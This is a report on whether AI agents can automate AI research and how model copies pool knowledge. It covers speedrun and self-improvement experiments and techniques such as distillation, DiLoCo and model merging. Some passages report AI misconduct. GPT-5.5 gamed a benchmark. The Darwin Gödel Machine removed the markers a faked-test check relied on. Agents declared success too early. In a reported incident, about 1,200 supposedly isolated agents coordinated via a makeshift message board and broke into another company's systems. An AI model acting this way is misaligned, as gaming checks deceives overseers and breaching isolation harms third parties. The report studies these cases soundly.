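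To get a cleaner comparison, METR ran its own agents on the speedrun and measured their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the researchers for the same money only when the budget is below this level.

METR first had to estimate the cost of the progress people had made. Two of the most successful contributors said that six of their records, which together saved 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. This is probably too low because it leaves out work such as the 500 hours one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas.

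Six models then started from the record of March 2026, with 32 chips each and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, and had a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

These amounts depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% gain costs people $10,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The 1.5% gain doesn't depend on that estimate and is the more informative result. The contest's maintainer judged about 60% of that gain good enough to adopt, and described the agents' changes as mostly fiddling with settings.

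### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty have a simple model for why an agent can be better than people on a small budget and worse on a large one. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but can reach only the low ones, while people pick slowly and can reach them all. In their formula,

apples left = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

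Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and picks those ten times as fast as people do for the same money.

| Budget | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $5,000. Running the agent again adds almost nothing, because it has already made the improvements it can find. A laboratory would do best to use the agent first and then return to human researchers, who build on its results at the same proportional rate as before. Each new agent therefore brings a jump in progress rather than a permanently faster pace. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to be hard to tell apart in practice, because companies release models often and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents.

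Andrej Karpathy had an autonomous agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed all of these improvements, but they were adjustments to known methods. From cases like this, Cunningham and Shetty estimated very loosely that the agents of March 2026 could do the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem before getting stuck.

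### The 52-fold speed-up and the research project

Anthropic's results look much larger. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

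One agent achieved a 52-fold improvement and another only 1.5% on similar work, most likely because the code they started from differed in efficiency. People had already spent two years removing inefficiencies from the NanoGPT contest code, whereas Anthropic's starting code evidently still had many. Similarly, on another benchmark, an agent made one calculation 142 times as fast by replacing slow, general-purpose code with a standard mathematical library. Such gains are useful wherever code is still inefficient, but they don't show what an agent would add to a laboratory's best methods.

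The comparison between models is more informative, since they all began with the same code. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold in less than a year means that the agents quickly became more capable. It doesn't show why, because Anthropic's staff and chips also contributed to the newer model.

Anthropic's second experiment left more for the agents to decide. It tested whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for instance, a method that reached 70% would close half of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which designed their own experiments and shared their findings, closed 97%.

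The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. The two people would have worked about 80 hours on an ordinary schedule, so the effort wasn't equal. This hardly matters to a company if the agents' hours are cheap. The more serious limitation is that the agents' method didn't transfer well to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. An agent that can test hundreds of ideas against a fixed score may find a method that suits only one set-up, much as the step size of 0.25 suited only two-kilometre deliveries.

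### Long runs without new ideas

If agents are mainly short of time, longer runs should help. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Elie Bakouch ran 18 leading models on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Each run used eight chips, had no internet access and lasted up to nine days. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600.

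| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Length of run | Gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5 came close to a record that a community of people had taken many months to reach. But its progress slowed sharply, from 280 steps saved on the first day to about 37 a day for the rest of the run. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and every winning ingredient resembled something already in the literature. Prime Intellect isn't sure whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest, which rewards small, safe changes.

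The models had mostly the same ideas, which weren't original, but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models gave up on an idea after a single bad run, or blamed it for failures caused by their own programming errors. Stronger ones, like good researchers, repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas when other parts of the method had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped when combined.

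Results were weaker in other tests. Prime Intellect reports that in NanoGPT-Bench, a similar test by the company Intology, agents recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months. On more open-ended work, Srikanth and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra's account of four attempts at fully autonomous research. The recurring failures included code that drifted from the original plan and agents that declared success too early. Srikanth and colleagues also cite two studies in which expert judges rated research ideas from language models as more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage shrank once people had carried the ideas out.

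### Why the loops level off

Some of these loops have limited room for improvement. The code that AlphaEvolve optimized took up about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could save no more than that. A self-editing agent can keep improving its harness, but the harness only helps a fixed model make better use of the abilities it already has. When Srikanth and colleagues put Fable 5 into their improved harness, the model's score on machine-learning contests changed by no more than the margin of error. On programming contests, however, the harness made more difference than the model. The much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the new harness, while Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the old one.

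Easy gains come first for both people and agents. METR estimates that each 1% improvement cost about $200 for the first records in the NanoGPT contest, and more than ten times as much later. Most of those early records used techniques that others had already paid to develop.

A loop can also keep raising its score without making anything better. In METR's experiment, the apparent progress of the two older models was luck, since a changed program can look like an improvement if it happens to run slightly faster once. GPT-5.5 sped up the training run by freezing part of the network as soon as accuracy was very close to the target, a trick that would be little use in other runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine once got around a check for faked test results by removing the markers the check relied on. Zitong Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that if an AI cannot tell whether its own work is good, an open-ended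 process may stop after the first round.

Hidden tests are a partial remedy. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² rejected had scored higher than the existing agent on the measure the agents could see. The AIDE² agents also became less prone to cheating, although nobody had selected them for that trait. Srikanth and colleagues had them write code for AI chips and checked whether it was still fast inside a real training run. The share of cases in which most of the apparent speed-up vanished, or the code crashed, fell from 55% to 32%. But hidden tests only work where somebody can say in advance what a good result is, which is hardest for the most original research.

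### Whether this is a general limit

Self-improvement may not always level off. Nearly all of these experiments kept the model fixed and lasted only days, whereas a company can use what its agents discover to build the next model, which then starts out more capable. The budgets were also tiny compared with what a large laboratory spends, and METR's agents spent 70% to 90% of theirs on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary.

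People kept making progress on problems where agents got stuck, which suggests that the agents had reached their own limits and not those of the problems. METR found that the human effort needed for a 1% gain in the NanoGPT contest stayed roughly constant as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, although it doubts that this would hold over a wider range. About a third of the contest's records from 2025 onwards were new inventions, compared with one of the first twenty.

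Those limits are moving. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that its automated system had cut the NanoGPT record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, nearly 3%. On the task Karpathy had set up for agents, it reached the previous best result 1.3 times as fast. Many automated systems had already worked on that task, so a better agent could evidently find substantial improvements that earlier ones had missed.

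Shallow ideas also matter. Together with moderate ones, they account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up in the NanoGPT contest. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from this kind of work, and that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart. Still, progress might not last without breakthroughs, since some of the routine gains came from tuning earlier inventions.

Cunningham and Shetty extend their model to the case where the apples make the agent taller. Here the apples are improvements to AI training, which produce a better AI model that can reach higher on the tree. The process sustains itself only where the apples are dense enough that a small increase in reach exposes enough new improvements to raise the next AI model's reach by more than that increase. If the tree has a gap, with few improvements between the easy ones and the very hard ones, agents will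 stall below it until people get them across.

No experiment has measured that density. The closest available evidence comes from comparing successive models on the same task. For example, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap, and Fable 5 closed 82% in a longer run. To use such comparisons, researchers would have to know how much of the newer model's advantage came from improvements that earlier models had found, and how much came from Anthropic's staff, data and chips.

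## How copies of a model can share what they learn

The Claude agents that closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's experiment shared their findings as they worked. How much such sharing can speed up research depends on what one copy of a model can pass to another and on how much the copies differ. Geoffrey Hinton has made the best-known argument that machines have a large advantage in sharing what they learn. His lectures on digital and biological intelligence include the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* in February 2024 and the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025.

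### Mortal and immortal knowledge

Digital computers use a lot of energy and need very precisely made chips. In return, the same weights behave the same way on any suitable machine. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls such a model immortal because people can load its weights onto new hardware when the old hardware fails.

Hinton contrasts this with "mortal" computation. An analog device, which represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages, could learn to exploit the quirks of its own components. It would need very little power and no precise manufacturing. But its learned settings would be lost if the device broke, and they would be useless in a second device with different quirks. The second device could learn from the first only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls "slow and painful". Brains have the same problem, which is why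 people have to teach through language and example.

Thousands of digital copies of a model can study different data and then average the changes that each would make to the weights. In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that all the copies then change their weights by this average, so each benefits from the experience of all the others. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

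In a CBS interview that Digital Scholarship excerpts, Hinton went further and suggested that chatbots have a better way than the brain of getting knowledge into their connections. He reasoned that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. His conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a model trained on vastly more text than any person has read could hold more knowledge even if it learned less from each page. Parallel copies explain how a model can get through that much text in a few months. Much of its knowledge also comes from people who had already pooled what they knew in writing.

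### Five ways to pass something on

The simplest way for one copy of a model to share what it has learned is to copy its weights to another. The receiving machine needs only the same program and enough memory, but the new weights overwrite whatever the receiving copy had learned on its own.

Averaging updates during training avoids this by keeping the copies identical. Suppose two copies of the delivery network both start with a weight of 1. One processes the two-kilometre delivery that took six minutes, which calls for a correction of 0.8. The other processes a one-kilometre delivery that took three minutes, which calls for a correction of 0.2. The average is 0.5, so both copies move to 1.5. Developers train nearly all large models this way. A single machine that processed both deliveries and averaged the corrections would also have arrived at 1.5, so the copies are effectively one learner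 spread over several machines. They need different data to gain anything, because if a thousand copies all processed the first delivery, the average correction would still be 0.8.

Developers can instead let copies train separately and average their weights at the end. This needs much less communication, but it can fail even when both copies have learned the same thing. For example, a network might predict delivery time by multiplying the distance by two weights in turn. If one copy has weights of 1 and 3 and the other has 3 and 1, both correctly predict three minutes per kilometre. Their average has weights of 2 and 2, which gives four minutes. Averaging works much better if the copies started from the same trained network and have changed only a little. Averaging a copy with weights of 1 and 3 and one with 1.1 and 2.73 gives 1.05 and 2.865, which multiply to almost exactly 3. Real networks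 have billions of weights, so researchers have to find out by experiment how far copies can drift before averaging stops working.

Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so the new model, or student, can have a completely different design. The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next words. If the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 60% and "surgeon" 30%, the student learns from one example that both would fit. But the student needs its own training, and it may miss any ability that the examples don't bring out. Epoch AI describes distillation as a way to spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. Distillation is also the closest machine equivalent of a school, since Hinton's analog devices would have to learn from one another in the same way.

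The last of the five channels is text, including code and stored notes. Any model that can read the text can use it, and so can people. Text is also the only channel available to copies whose weights stay frozen while they work. But some skills are hard to put into words, and every copy has to reread a note each time it needs the information.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes this channel at an unusual scale. About 10,000 agents, all running on the same internal model, proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave their solution to the larger group. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the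 model. Written results remain useful after such a change, though adjustments worked out for the old weights may not.

While solving the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is roughly one message per 48,000 tokens, so most of what an agent worked out probably never reached the others.

It is also hard to stop agents from communicating through text. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate, and went on to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

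### Forty seconds or 13,000 years

According to Hinton's abstract for the Bristol lecture, machines are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. A simple calculation gives a larger number. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits, which a data-centre link carrying 400 gigabits a second can send in 40 seconds. *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* puts human communication at about 39 to 60 bits a second. At 39, a person would have to talk for about 13,000 years to convey as many bits, because the link is about ten billion times as fast.

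The table shows how long the same link would take for each channel.

| Channel | What the sender transmits | Time on the link | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | All the weights, once | 40 seconds | Nothing |
| Averaging updates | A change to every weight, at every training step | 40 seconds per step | More training steps |
| Averaging separately trained weights | All the weights, after training | 40 seconds | Testing whether the average works |
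| Distillation | A billion tokens of the teacher's output | Less than 0.1 seconds | Training the student |
| Text | Ten pages of notes | Less than a millionth of a second | Reading the notes at every use |

Averaging updates requires by far the most communication. Over 100,000 training steps, exchanging the updates would take 46 days on a single link, so developers use many fast links at once and put the chips close together. For distillation and text, sending the file takes almost no time, and nearly all the effort goes into learning from it or reading it.

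The 13,000 years also overstate the difference in how much knowledge is transferred, since a model's weights take up more bits than the knowledge they store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights would hold two trillion bits, and the lecture would still take about 1,600 years. Comparing copying with a single speaker and a single listener also makes human teaching look slower than it is, because one lecturer can address a thousand people and one book can reach millions.

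A bigger problem is that the calculation covers everything a model knows, but working copies need to share only what they have newly learned. In reinforcement learning, an agent may spend hours on a task and then receive a single score. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so a thousand copies that each attempt a hundred tasks would get at most 100,000 bits from their scores, which would take about 43 minutes to read aloud. If the copies shared these lessons by averaging their weights, each would have to send the change to every weight, or 16 trillion bits.

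Nobody could learn the skill by listening to 43 minutes of passes and failures, because the scores mean little without the attempts. The attempts contain error messages and measurements that a better learning algorithm could use. The speed of the link reveals almost nothing about how much the copies have learned, and faster links don't help much if each copy gets only a little useful information from hours of work.

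### Copying knowledge and merging it

The arithmetic supports the claim that a machine can almost instantly receive what another has already learned. But it doesn't follow that a million copies can each learn something different and then all know everything, because merging new knowledge is itself a learning problem.

Merging is hard even for the two delivery copies, one trained in the city and the other in the country, because no single weight suits both places. A network with a second input, for whether the delivery is in a city, could learn both lessons, but somebody would have to add that input and train the new network on deliveries from both places. A large language model can store both lessons more easily because its inputs already distinguish one situation from another. It still has to learn when each lesson applies, and training on the new material can damage older abilities.

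Developers can avoid merging weights by collecting the copies' experiences, training one model on all of them, and copying the result to every machine. This is probably the most dependable method, since it relies on ordinary training. But a lesson can't spread until the developer has collected the data, trained the new model and tested it, which may take weeks or months even though the final copying takes seconds. A written note can reach every copy the same day, though it may convey less.

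People have the same difficulty combining what they have learned separately, and they have fewer ways of doing it, so machines keep an advantage under either claim. The advantage is much larger and more certain for knowledge that one model already has than for knowledge scattered among many.

### Training once and running many copies

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion mostly depend only on the first claim. Training a human researcher takes decades and produces one researcher, whereas a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. If training cost $1 billion and the company ran a million copies, training would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Epoch AI points out that this justifies spending far more on training one model than anybody could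 spend on training one person.

Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the chips produce more than twice the output. Its model makes two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies do twice as much work. The second is that a developer can trade training compute for running compute: if training compute falls by some factor x, the same output needs x^c times as much compute for running the model. Together they give

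output = constant × (running compute) × (training compute)^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, but this estimate is very uncertain. With c at 1, a developer that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output, because it has twice as many copies and each does twice as much with the same computing power. If the output is more chips, growth becomes faster than exponential. In Epoch AI's simplified economy, each doubling of the stock of chips eventually doubles training compute, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c.

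Both assumptions fail eventually. The trade between training and running compute has usually worked over only a few powers of ten, and no amount of training could reduce the computation needed to produce a word to zero. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns for only a limited number of doublings. It also calls it unrealistic to assume that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers. This matters for research because of the penalty for parallel work discussed earlier.

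Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

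The Navier–Stokes run offers a rough check on the second number. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, each produced about 1.2 million tokens per eight-hour day. That rate would lower the estimate to about 8 million researchers, still within the range. At its estimated capacity, OpenAI could produce all 130 billion tokens in 19 minutes, although the internal model may have needed more computing power per token than the models used for that estimate.

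A larger uncertainty is whether a system that could replace an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, as Chan and colleagues assume. If it cost a hundred times as much, the estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to 200,000, still far more than any AI company employs. The method comes from Epoch AI, which applied it only to tasks that AI could already do. Applied to research as a whole, it estimates the size of the workforce after full automation, but not how much those millions of copies would add to one another's work.

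### Do identical copies have the same ideas?

If a million copies of a model all think of the same experiment, the company has paid to run them all but has only one idea to test. There is some evidence that this could be a problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, measured how similar a model's repeated answers to open-ended requests were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Even with settings that encourage variety, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers. The paper reports that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the results fell into two main groups, with time as a river or as a weaver.

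*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the measure exaggerates the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in about 80% of the 750 answers, but there were also many rarer comparisons, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, so neither shows whether a million copies are less inventive than a million researchers.

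The sameness of copies matters less when they can divide up the work. A thousand identical copies can test a thousand different settings if something assigns one to each. A coordinating agent can also show each copy which ideas are already taken and ask for a different one. This helps until the copies run out of ideas worth testing. Adding other models may not supply many more ideas, since the different models in Prime Intellect's NanoGPT runs had mostly the same ones.

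Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, give a formula for how much evidence a group of agents can miss. They count "effective channels", the number of independent lines of reasoning in the group's output, and assume that each one reveals a share α of the evidence still missing. After K channels, the share still missing is at most (1−α)^K. If α is 0.3, sixteen independent agents would leave less than 1% missing. But if sixteen copies reason so similarly that they count as only two channels, up to 49% could still be missing.

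Their experiments are consistent with this. In some configurations, two different agents did at least as well as sixteen identical ones. Giving agents different personas while keeping the same set of models also helped a little. On one set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 86.5% with two identical agents to 89.7% with sixteen, while sixteen agents with different personas reached 92.1%. These were small models voting on questions with known answers, so the results provide little evidence about how large models would do at original research.

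Mixing models may not be enough, either. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that neither random variation nor teams of different models prevented agents from converging. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results if mixed teams get more answers right but still produce similar work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but also more alike. Similarly, every copy of a model in a laboratory could do good research while the laboratory explores fewer directions.

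The Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence that copies of one model can be useful for original work. But OpenAI deliberately varied the agents' work by asking some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It also encouraged groups to try different approaches before it passed ideas between them. OpenAI didn't report a comparison with a smaller team, so outsiders can't tell whether 10,000 agents were much better than 1,000.

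Copies that share everything immediately avoid repeating one another's mistakes, but they also lose the differences that make their work worth combining. If they work apart for longer, they can follow more unusual ideas, but they duplicate more effort and are harder to merge if their weights are also changing.

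## Experiments on combining what separate copies have learned

Researchers have measured how long copies of a network can train separately before their weights become hard to combine. An early reason to do so came from phones, which could learn from what their owners type, although that text is often too private or too bulky to send to a data centre. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes federated averaging, a method that leaves the text on the phone. Each phone trains its own copy of a network for a while and sends only its weight changes to a server, which averages them into a shared network. This method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging updates at every training step, and it also worked when the devices held different amounts and kinds of data.

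The copies had to start from the same weights, however. McMahan and colleagues trained two copies of a digit-recognition network on separate small sets of examples and then averaged their weights. The averaged network was better than both copies when they had started from the same random weights, but worse than either when they had started from different ones.

### Training with rare communication

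Exchanging updates at every step is practical only over very fast links. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let the copies train apart for hundreds of steps at a time. One round works like this:

1. Every copy receives the same shared weights.
2. Each copy trains on its own portion of the data for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each copy works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
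4. The system averages these changes.
5. It moves the shared weights in the average direction, adding some of the movement from earlier rounds, and the next round begins.

Suppose two copies of the delivery network start a round with a weight of 2 and finish with 2.6 and 2.4. Their changes of 0.6 and 0.4 average 0.5, so plain averaging would give a shared weight of 2.5. If earlier rounds also raised the weight, step 5 moves it further, perhaps to 2.7. This extra movement, called momentum, mattered because plain averaging performed poorly in these experiments.

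Douillard and colleagues measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. Eight copies of a model with 150 million weights reached a perplexity of 15.02. Conventional training on the same amount of data reached a slightly worse 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Each of the eight copies learned from a different kind of text, but when the researchers divided the text at random instead, the perplexity was almost the same, at 15.08. Copies that exchanged changes every 1,000 steps had a perplexity only 2.9% higher than copies that did so every 50.

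In these numbers, sharing appears to improve the model, but part of the gain has nothing to do with sharing. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that a single copy, with no others to learn from, also beats conventional training if it takes the momentum step every 30 steps. They also divided a fixed amount of data among more and more copies, which shows more directly how much the division harms performance. The table gives the change in loss relative to conventional training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

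| Weights in the model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Dividing the work hurts performance less in larger models. At 2.4 billion weights, eight copies do 1.1% worse than conventional training, or about 1.5% worse than a single copy that also takes the momentum step. The gap for four copies did not shrink further at 10 billion weights, though Charles and colleagues had predicted the settings for that size instead of tuning them by trial.

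Even a 1% higher loss takes a lot of compute to make up. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that eight copies need about 1.5 times as much compute as one to reach the same performance. If the compute needed kept rising at that rate, 10,000 copies would need six times as much as one. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 copies, so the sixfold figure is only a rough guide.

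In DiLoCo, every copy has to wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method that removes most of the waiting. A central program combines whichever copies are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. The team simulated the failures that would occur with 1.2 million chips if each failed about once a year. The chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training, and the finished models did about equally well on text and image tests.

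Some waiting is still useful. In a test with two kinds of chip running at different speeds, the central program at first never waited for a second copy, so it often updated the shared weights from only one. The average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for more copies brought it back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

### Volunteers on the internet

Copies that communicate rarely enough can be trained anywhere. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. At least 70 participants took part and could join or leave as they liked, with up to 20 contributing to each round. In each round they trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged changes for 70 seconds, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

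To keep the exchange short, each copy sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096 weights, rounded to two bits each. It saved the rest and added them to its changes in the next round. Because anyone could join, a checking program tested whether each contribution improved the model's predictions. Participants lost points if their changes helped more with randomly chosen text than with their assigned training text, which suggested they had copied somebody else's work.

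Covenant-72B performed about as well as comparable models trained in data centres. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. The two models had different data and training recipes, so the scores can't be used to measure exactly how much training over the internet hurt performance. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned now.

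Each Covenant participant needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips to hold a whole copy of the model. Two other projects split the model between participants, so each needed only enough memory for a piece of it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, that trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have, and the model ended up nearly as good as a centrally trained one.

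In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a larger model, with 100 billion weights spread over 48 chips in five data centres. It trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in a single place. But the team stopped after 1.1 billion tokens, far short of the 2 trillion suggested by a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight. The experiment therefore shows that the connections work, but not that such a network can produce a good model.

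The Agora run also shows that how easily a model can be copied depends on who holds its weights. No participant ever has the whole model, so none can copy it. Avraham and colleagues designed the system this way so that the people who contribute computing power keep the value of what they train.

All of these runs used far less compute than the leading companies use. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute behind the biggest models. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23 operations, no more than the largest of those earlier runs. Compute for internet training has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the leading models, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

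### Merging finished specialists

DiLoCo's copies synchronize every few hundred steps, so they never drift far apart. Merging models after they have finished training is a harder test, and closer to the popular picture of machines that learn different things and then pool what they have learned.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained nine specialists from the same base model, in subjects such as algebra, chemistry and programming. They repeated this for seven sizes of model, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and tested 10,866 merged models in all. The average loss followed a simple formula:

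average loss = floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists in the merged model and b is a small correction. Both the floor and A tend to be lower for larger models. If b is ignored, merging five specialists brings 90% of the improvement from merging all nine.

The formula has the same form as the one for the error in an average of noisy measurements, and for a similar reason. Each specialist's changes to the weights are partly shared with the others and partly its own, and averaging cancels much of the individual part. That helps overall, but it may also cancel some of the specialist's own skill. In an equal average of nine models, each model's changes count for only a ninth. Wang and colleagues averaged the loss over different combinations of specialists, so their formula doesn't show how much skill each specialist lost in its own subject.

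An earlier experiment on image recognition does show this. In *TIES-Merging* (2023), Prateek Yadav and colleagues combined eight copies of a network, each trained on a different task, such as reading house numbers or recognising traffic signs. Their own method discards small changes and, where training moved the same parameter in opposite directions in different copies, keeps the direction with the larger total change. The table shows average accuracy over the eight tasks.

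| Approach | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Eight specialists, each on its own task | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| One network trained on all eight tasks | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Merged with the TIES method | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| Merged by plain averaging | 65.8% | 79.6% |

With the better merging method, the smaller network lost about 17 percentage points and the larger one about eight. Networks trained on everything together lost only one or two points, so they had room for all eight skills and the larger losses came from merging. Wang and colleagues report that their merged language models came much closer to matching joint training. They trained their specialist models on related subjects, using solutions written by a single model, so the specialists' changes probably conflicted less.

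Training specialist models for longer can make the model merged from them worse, even when the specialists themselves improve. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares specialists after 256 and 2,048 training steps. On language tasks, the longer training raised the specialists' accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but every merging method gave results at least 2.4% worse. On image tasks, the specialists improved by 1.6%, while the models merged with three common methods got about 3% worse. This counts against the claim that machines can pool whatever they learn, because the copy that has trained longest on a hard skill is the one whose learning would be most useful to share. Merging early and often, as DiLoCo does, avoids much of the problem.

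### Robots with different bodies

Robotics researchers have mostly pooled data instead of merging weights. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms practise picking objects out of bins. Over two months the arms made about 800,000 attempts, which would have taken one arm between one and two and a half years. A single network learned from all of the attempts. The arms were the same model, so they could all run the same weights, and the network learned to handle small differences in camera angle and wear.

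Sharing is harder when the robots have different bodies. Weights that close a two-fingered gripper may produce useless or dangerous movements on an arm with different joints. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration of 21 institutions, collected over a million recordings from 22 types of robot to see how much they could learn from one another. The researchers converted the recordings to a common format that described how the gripper moved, but the same command could still produce different movements on different robots.

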